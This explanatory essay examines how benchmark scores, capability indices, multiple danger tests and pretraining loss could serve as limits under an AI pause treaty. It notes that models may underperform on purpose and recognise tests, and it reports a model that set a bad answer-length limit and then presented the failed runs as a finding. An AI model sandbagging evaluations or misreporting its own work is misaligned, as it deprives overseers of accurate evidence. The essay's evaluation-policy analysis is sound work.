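Under this scheme, a developer commits a violation by carrying on after it has built a dangerous model, not by building one. An honest developer therefore has less to fear from a bad result than it would under a ban, although a pause could still cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The proposal does not specify what result counts as failing, which it describes as one of the scheme's most important and most difficult parts. It also does not define which models are "similar", and it acknowledges that a model might already be so dangerous that pausing its training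 is not enough.

Regulators could try to act earlier by forecasting. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it noted that some dangers, such as AI automating AI research, can arise before a model's public release. It therefore extrapolated from past trends to models that developers might build over the next six months. A treaty could use such a forecast to set a safety margin. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of leading models since 2024 doubles about every 89 days, so it roughly quadruples in six months. To give regulators six months' warning, a treaty would have to stop developers at about a quarter of the time horizon that regulators considered dangerous. The margin would be too small if progress sped up, and it would rule out many harmless models if progress slowed.

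### Developers would want low scores

Developers normally want high scores because they attract customers and investors, and the known abuses of benchmarks mostly inflate the results. If the test questions are in a model's training data, the model can memorize the answers, which researchers call contamination. A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues described this practice on a popular public ranking. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so even without the questions, a company could raise its result by training on similar work, sometimes without meaning to.

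Developers normally gain from high benchmark scores, but if a score can trigger a pause, they gain from staying just below the limit. Defenses against inflated scores then do little good. Testers usually look for contamination by writing fresh questions and checking whether the score drops. A model that performs below its real ability may do equally badly on old and new questions, so testers would learn nothing from the comparison. A rule that companies must publish every result has a similar weakness, because it stops them from hiding failures when a pause would make them want to hide successes.

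A company can get a low score without fraud by stopping work on its prompts and tools while the score is still rising, then honestly reporting the result. A company that wanted a high score would keep adjusting them until the score stopped rising. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that developers who test their own models may, "intentionally or not", do so in a way that keeps the models below the danger threshold.

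Contamination would still cause trouble under a pause, but the inflated scores would now count against the developer. A developer that accidentally trained on test answers could exceed the limit without having built a more capable model, and would then have to prove that its score overstated the model's ability.

Models can also underperform on purpose. This is more worrying if they can tell when somebody is testing them, and there is evidence that they often can. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A low score is harder to trust when a model can recognize a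 test, even though recognizing one doesn't mean that the model will behave differently.

### One model can have many scores

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They choose the model's instructions and tools, how many attempts it gets at each task, and how much computation it may use. These choices all affect the score, so a limit of "86% on this benchmark" is incomplete unless the treaty specifies them.

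METR measured part of this effect when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both systems and estimated their time horizons.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

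o3 would violate a 90-minute limit if it were tested on Vivaria, but not if it were tested on Inspect. Some of the differences may be due to chance, including the large one for Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o and o3 got significantly better task scores on Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's prompts and tools probably helped them perform slightly better.

Changing the tasks made a bigger difference. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. A treaty with a three-hour limit would still have allowed GPT-5 in December and banned it in February.

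The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and sometimes succeeds on the rest. METR runs each task six times and counts the failures as well as the successes. If a treaty counted a task as solved whenever any of many attempts worked, GPT-5's success rate on these tasks would rise from about half to about two-thirds. Counting any success is fairer for a hacker who can retry until something works, but METR's method is fairer for a task where the first mistake ends the attempt.

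Restricting tools and attempts in a test can even hide faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, apparently beginning with the arrival of models that reason at length. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2 that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier data from the test for comparison. A pause that relied on a test like this might have missed the acceleration.

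Negotiators could fix the testing procedure in advance, down to the exact prompts, but the score would become less informative as people found better ways to use the same model. If they let the testers update the procedure, a model that was legal in March could become illegal in June because somebody wrote better tools for it. The treaty would have to specify whether its developer had violated the pause and whether it had to delete the model.

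### Tests that run out of difficulty

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them. This happened quickly with MMLU, the test in PauseAI's rule. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Random guessing would give 25%, and a legitimate score can't be much higher than 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

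Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be random noise. A limit of 86% would ban all of them, one of 95% would never ban anything, and one of 90% would ban some of them partly by luck. As Ho and colleagues explain, a test can compare models only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them, and models pass through that range quickly.

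METR's tests saturate in a different way. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the tests can no longer show where its ability ends, so the range of plausible estimates becomes very wide. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. Her colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR has since labeled all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

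Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to it. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. It used estimates for the rest.

These errors matter more for a fixed limit than for an estimate of how fast time horizons are growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift each model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.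 A model measured at 10 hours could then have a true time horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Over short periods, even the order of models is uncertain. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error margins for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update to its methods added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of the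 designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Such tasks are closer to the work that might make AI dangerous, but a computer can't mark them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. A violation rule based on such tasks would depend on the opinion of whoever marked them.

### Combining many tests into one scale

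A capabilities index avoids tying a limit to one test that will soon be too easy. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who have taken different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

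where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results at once.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units above it should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link the tests. Testers could therefore retire saturated benchmarks and add harder ones while keeping the same scale. Epoch sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

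An index is probably harder to manipulate than a single test, because a model would have to do badly on many tests to lower its score. But an index score is also less directly tied to any particular danger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch expects from its own employees.

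Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Temperature does, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large a change as from 20 to 30. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better.

The ECI's equations do not solve the problem, because the choice of curve determines which gains count as equal. The standard curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the results about as well and give different gaps. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the broad picture would stay much the same. The larger problem is that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their time. If AI progress slowed while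 new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, the scores might still rise steadily. The equations can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the results show only the order of the models.

Time horizons have the same weakness. If every extra hour were an equal gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Counting doublings instead doesn't fully solve this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

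How much this matters depends on the rule. A rule that no new model may score higher than GPT-5 only requires the scores to rank models correctly, and Lewis thinks they still roughly do. Such a ranking would make the 2023 letter's comparison with GPT-4 much more precise, at least for models whose scores are not close together. A rule that capability may rise by no more than 10 points a year requires every point to represent the same increase in capability, and so does any rule that extrapolates from existing models to set a limit far above them.

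### A limit at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) relies on that kind of extrapolation. It proposes that AI companies promise to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the ECI, and more after that. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant.

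ptd arrives at the figure of 205 by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and the damage from arguably the worst AI attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169 points. ptd then assumes that every 5 additional points double the danger, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

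The scores are consistent if the hack did $4.5 billion in damage, the middle of its range. The nuclear accident did about 156 times as much damage, which is 7.3 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that adds 36 points to the hack's 169, for a total of 205.

ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the result is sensitive to it. If danger doubles every 4 points, the same reasoning gives 198, and if it doubles every 6 points, it gives 213. ptd cites an estimate that AI able to outperform top experts would arrive at about 210, so a fairly small error could put the trigger after the event it is meant to precede. There is also no particular reason to expect 5 points near 200 to mean what they meant near 150. Models at that level will probably need harder benchmarks, and the results on those benchmarks will help to determine what 205 points means.

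A rough number may be good enough to trigger a commitment to spend more on safety. If it turns out to be too low, companies will do extra safety research somewhat early. ptd presents the proposal as a middle ground that could set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause. Using 205 to trigger this spending seems more reasonable than using it to ban every model that exceeds it.

### Better tests and the burden of proof

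Supporters of score limits can answer some of these objections by having outsiders run the tests instead of the developers. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Under the shared-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, one organization would run the same tests on every company's models and apply the same thresholds. It would have no product of its own to protect, and it could try hard to elicit a model's full capabilities even if the developer didn't want it to.

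An outside tester still needs access and the freedom to report. Despite Anthropic's redactions to its October 2026 assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. That might satisfy a domestic regulator that trusts METR, but a rival government would have to accept a ruling that a model was below the limit without seeing why.

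Secret tests would prevent companies from training on the questions or otherwise preparing for them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests openly available models only through services that retain no data. But secrecy mainly protects against scores that are too high. A model that generally performs below its ability will also do so on questions it has never seen.

The most useful response is to require a minimum elicitation effort. A treaty could require that testers have good tools, a generous computation budget and several attempts, and that the highest credible score counts. METR already does some of this. Its staff adjust the set-up on a few practice tasks before the main test, then check afterwards whether the model had enough computation and whether it cheated. The highest score should count because a success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure may only mean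 that nobody found the right way to bring it out. Drawing out a dangerous ability could itself cause harm if the testers are careless.

Some uncertainty will still remain, so a treaty has to assign the burden of proof. Suppose it bans models with a time horizon above 24 hours, and testers estimate a model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. The model is legal if the regulator has to prove a violation, but illegal if the developer has to prove compliance, because its time horizon could be well above 24 hours.

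AI companies have already faced a version of this choice. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could neither prove nor rule out that some of their 2025 models posed certain weapons-related risks, so they released them with extra safeguards. Placing the burden of proof on the developer would also restore some of its incentive to test thoroughly, because a careless test with a wide margin of error would no longer help it. But when tests saturate, developers may be unable to prove that a new model is below the limit, and the rule would then ban new frontier models regardless of their real abilities.

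## Uneven capabilities: passing some danger tests and failing others

A pause that relies on danger tests will need several of them, because a model that can break into computer networks may be of little use to someone making a biological weapon. A model passes a danger test by showing the dangerous ability, so a pass counts against its developer. AI models have jagged capabilities, meaning that they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder, so a model will often pass some tests and fail others. A treaty therefore has to specify which tests, and how many, a model must pass before its developer has violated the pause.

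The word "jagged" goes back to an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) used it for the uneven boundary between tasks that GPT-4 did well and seemingly similar ones that it did badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 to develop and market a new product completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality (summarized in Business Data Solutions, 2026). Another task was a business case designed so that the AI would fail, in which the consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Of those working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

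Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still use the term. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

### Between fields, between similar tasks, and between tests and work

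Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its capabilities index for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. (ptd's figure of 169 for GPT-6 Astra presumably comes from a later calculation.) GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A treaty that banned any model more capable than Fable 5.1 would ban GPT-6 Astra if capability were measured by the overall score, but would allow it under the software engineering score, which is probably a better measure of its ability to attack computer systems.

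The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has similarly uneven capabilities. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Models can also be uneven within a field. GPT-6 Astra solved everything in the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but scored only 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether models can complete realistic programming tasks by typing commands. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier scored higher than the earlier Nova Pro on cybersecurity knowledge, but that practical hacking exercises showed no change in risk. A regulator who tested only knowledge would have concluded that the newer model was more dangerous.

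The gap between tests and real work is harder to measure, because somebody has to judge the work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both averaged 65%. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index but fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November.

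Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test. When the researchers asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's style, the result was too cluttered to use. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

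The Remote Labor Index, a broader measure, shows a similar gap, though the gap is shrinking quickly. The index consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

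Danger tests probably overstate some models' practical abilities in the same way, since they too need clear tasks that testers can grade. But a model that fails an employer's standard can still be dangerous, because an attacker can correct its mistakes, discard bad attempts and use the parts that work.

### Removing one ability from a model

Developers can also make a model's capabilities uneven on purpose. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse of the downloadable model. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

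The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points the uncut version had gained over K3. Most of the gain seems to have come from training that wasn't specifically about attacks. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, with consistent improvements in all of them. A model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs presumably also gets better at exploiting them.

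The size of the gain would still have been hard to predict from other tests. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's benchmark for long programming projects, compared with 55.95% for K3. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a regulator who watched only the programming benchmark would have seen a modest improvement while the hacking score more than doubled.

Suppose a treaty banned models that solve more than 85% of the tasks in the hacking test. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would be illegal, as would a rival DeepSeek model that scored 85.7%, but Moonshot could release K3.1 Pro itself, which scored 81%. The limit would have worked in the sense that Moonshot would have made its model less capable of attacks, but the legal model is probably almost as useful to an attacker as DeepSeek's. The reduction also may not last, because other people can train a downloadable model further and nobody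 can recall the copies.

### Three rules for combining tests

A treaty with several danger tests could ban a model that passes any of them, a model that passes all of them, or a model whose average score is too high. Suppose there are five tests, each scored out of 100, and a model passes a test by scoring above 60. The table gives invented scores for two versions of one model. The first version is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else. For the second version, the developer improves most of the model's abilities but removes chemistry from its training data.

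| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 92 | 95 |
| Help with biological weapons | 35 | 80 |
| Help with chemical weapons | 40 | 30 |
| Automating AI research | 48 | 85 |
| Evading human oversight | 25 | 75 |
| **Average** | 48 | 73 |
| Rule: any pass triggers the ban | Banned | Banned |
| Rule: all five must pass | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rule: average above 60 | Allowed | Banned |

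The rule that bans a model only if it passes every danger test is the easiest to defeat. The later version is dangerous in four ways, but its low chemistry score keeps it legal. The developer could preserve that one weakness and improve everything else without limit. Moonshot's experience suggests that removing training data doesn't always lower a score far enough, but the developer needs it to work in only one area.

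An average hides a single dangerous strength. The first version scores 92 on hacking but is legal because it does badly on the other tests. The result also depends on how negotiators divide the dangers into tests. If they replaced the hacking test with three similar ones and the first version scored 92 on each, its average would rise from 48 to 61 and it would become illegal. If they instead added three tests on which the later version scored zero, that version's average would fall from 73 to 46 and it would become legal. In both cases, the model's legal status would change without any change to the model, so states and companies would have good reason to fight over the list of tests.

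Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing on every test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the evidence on biological weapons covers the model's knowledge, its performance as an agent, its refusals and how much it helps people. The evidence on chemical weapons comes from a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the report cautions that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make weapons. An average of a knowledge test score and the result of a trial with human participants would be hard to interpret.

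The rule that any pass triggers the ban catches both versions. It also resembles what AI companies already do. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, companies with published safety frameworks check whether a model has any of the dangerous capabilities they have listed, and use the result when deciding on safeguards or further development.

### False alarms

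The weakness of this rule is that every additional test is another chance for a harmless model to fall foul of it. Suppose there are ten independent tests, and a harmless model has a 5% chance of passing each one by mistake. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If companies submit five harmless models a year, the chance that at least one triggers the ban is about 92%. That chance would be lower if the tests tend to go wrong together, for instance because they share faulty software. The chance for a single model would then be between 5% and 40%.

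Regulators could make each test stricter. If the chance of a false pass were 0.5% per test, the chance of at least one false pass in ten tests would be about 5%, but stricter tests would also miss more models that are dangerous. Regulators could also repeat any test that a model passes and count only two passes in a row. With independent errors, this would reduce the chance of a false trigger across ten tests to about 2.5%. But if one test detects a real danger 80% of the time, requiring two passes would lower that to 64%.

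A rule could also be triggered only when a model passes two different tests, which would lower the chance that a harmless model triggers it to about 9%. But the first version in the table would be legal again, because hacking is its only dangerous ability.

Repeating the test seems better, especially if the treaty separates a warning from a violation. When a model first passes a danger test, the developer could have to stop briefly while testers check the result, and only a confirmed pass would count as a breach. A false alarm would then delay the developer by some weeks instead of leading to an accusation that it had broken an international agreement.

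### When failing one test should clear a model

Requiring a model to pass several danger tests makes more sense when the tests cover necessary steps toward the same harm. The Frontier Model Forum calls such steps bottlenecks. If experts believe that novices can't make a biological weapon without laboratory skills, testers can check whether a model gives novices those skills. A model that doesn't may pose little risk even if it can answer difficult questions about biology.

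A treaty could therefore use both kinds of rule. It would ban a model if, for at least one danger, the model passed the tests for every necessary step. A single weakness would clear the model of only one danger. To avoid the ban, a developer would have to leave the model unable to complete at least one necessary step toward each listed harm, which is much closer to the treaty's purpose.

This approach depends on experts identifying the right steps. The Forum warns that a model might fail a test of inventing new biological threats and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

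An attacker can combine models, too. One might be good at generating ideas but poor at working out the details, while another has the opposite strengths. Each would be legal under the treaty, but together they could get an attacker past both obstacles. Testing every pair would take a lot of work, since 20 models form 190 pairs. Testers could avoid most of this work by pairing each new model with the best available model for each step it fails.

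Some developers reach an overall judgment without a formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* weighs all four kinds of evidence and rates the model's biological weapons risk as "Limited", on the grounds that the model adds almost nothing to what openly available models can already do. This comparison is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release one more model, but if a pause used it as a limit, the permitted level of danger would rise each time somebody published a more capable open model.

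### Whether one general ability makes this a minor problem

The rules for combining tests matter much less if the tests usually give the same result. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single overall score might identify nearly all the dangerous models.

There is strong evidence that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, agreed almost as closely (median 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (median 0.79).

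Researchers also calculate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor can explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half for the benchmarks behind Epoch's index. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79.4% across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings.

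Some of this agreement exists only because newer models are better at almost everything. A comparison that includes both GPT-2, from 2019, and a model from 2025 will show a high correlation between nearly any two tests. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to all the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. During a pause, regulators would mostly compare models of similar age, so the lower figure is more relevant.

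Even if a general factor explains 79.4% of the variance in test scores, there is room for dangerous exceptions. When the factor explains a share R of the variance on a test, the standard deviation among models with the same general ability is √(1 − R) times the standard deviation among all models, or 0.45 times for R = 0.794. If scores on a danger test had a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, it would still be about 9 points among models with equal general ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one model in six would score at least 9 points higher than its general ability suggests. If R were 0.5, the remaining standard deviation would be 14 points.

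Zhu also tested whether one factor is enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Several factors predicted the missing scores slightly better than one with the statistical methods that fit best, but the single factor did better with another family of methods. The evidence for additional factors is therefore fairly weak.

It is less clear that the pattern holds for danger tests. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and paid work, but not weapons or cyberattacks. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured weaponization risk and found that scores had a significant negative correlation with general capability. Safer models probably score higher on those measurements. If so, more capable models were also more hazardous, which suggests that dangerous knowledge rises with general ability. There is much less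 evidence about whether models can act on that knowledge, which Amazon's hacking exercises showed is a separate question.

In the Claudiness analysis, Epoch AI distinguishes two possible reasons for the correlation. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them.

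Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at tasks that require acting on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches the company's priorities, though the pattern was only borderline significant. Hacking and programming seem harder to separate, since the released Kimi model kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed the relevant material. Biology and chemistry may be easier to separate from other abilities because they depend more on facts that a model has to memorize.

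If the correlation between abilities is contingent, a pause could itself weaken it. If a treaty limited only the overall score, developers would have a reason to improve the abilities customers pay for most and neglect others that also raise the score. The overall score could then stay the same while one of the favored abilities became dangerous.

A general score is still useful for deciding which models need expensive tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes how companies compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, using benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad ability. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can usually skip the more demanding danger tests. The Forum adds that a new kind of ability, such as help with laboratory work, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on general benchmarks.

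Specialized systems need an exception too. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. An equally specialized system for designing viruses would get a very low general score, so it would never be tested under a treaty that used that score to decide which models to test.

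## Pretraining loss as a common limit

Danger tests cover only the dangers someone has thought to test for. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a broader measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and base shared safety standards on the result. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that the measure was valuable but had three drawbacks as a limit.

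### How the measure works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its pretraining loss, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that really did come next. The loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^L.

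Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% the first time, 50% the second and 10% the third. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.03, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.8. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

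Lower loss suggests a stronger base model because many abilities help with prediction. Predicting the next line of a program is easier if you understand what the program does, and predicting the end of a proof is easier if you can follow the argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. But all the models compared used the same collection of text, way of dividing it into tokens and basic design, whereas rival companies' models differ in all three.

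Loss has some advantages over compute and some benchmarks as a basis for a pause. Cleaner data, a better model design and distillation from a stronger teacher all lower the loss, so a limit on loss would cover models improved in these ways however little compute the developer used. Better pretraining methods therefore wouldn't weaken it as they weaken a fixed compute limit. Developers can also follow the loss during a run and stop before they reach the limit, which they can't do with a benchmark that requires a finished model.

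### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code kept out of training. The table converts some of these losses (L) into perplexity and into the typical probability the model gave the right token, e^(−L).

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
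| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models enter the window between 0.68 and 0.70. He admits that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that companies may not be testing for them (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The window is a forecast, and he did not propose either end of it as the limit.

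The proposal does not yet include a numerical limit. Developers would agree on a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

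Developers would therefore stop at a set loss, but could resume only once someone judged a new monitoring method good enough to count as a successor. Pachocki does not specify who would decide. He also expects the main methods of checking models to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested, so the milestone could become harder to reach while developers waited. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

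Any particular limit would also be hard to justify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's mathematics results began at a loss of about 0.76, but people learned this only afterwards. A limit of 0.70 would mark the edge of developers' experience, much like the compute thresholds that lawmakers set just above existing models.

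Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. There must be some floor, because text is never completely predictable. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), the exponent behind the 15% rule for fine-tuning. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about six times as much compute. If it is 0.65, the same step takes about 190 times as much. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be close to today's models or far beyond them, depending on the floor.

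### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for years and then dropped. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one.

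The choice of line greatly affects when developers would reach a limit. A company at 0.76 would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

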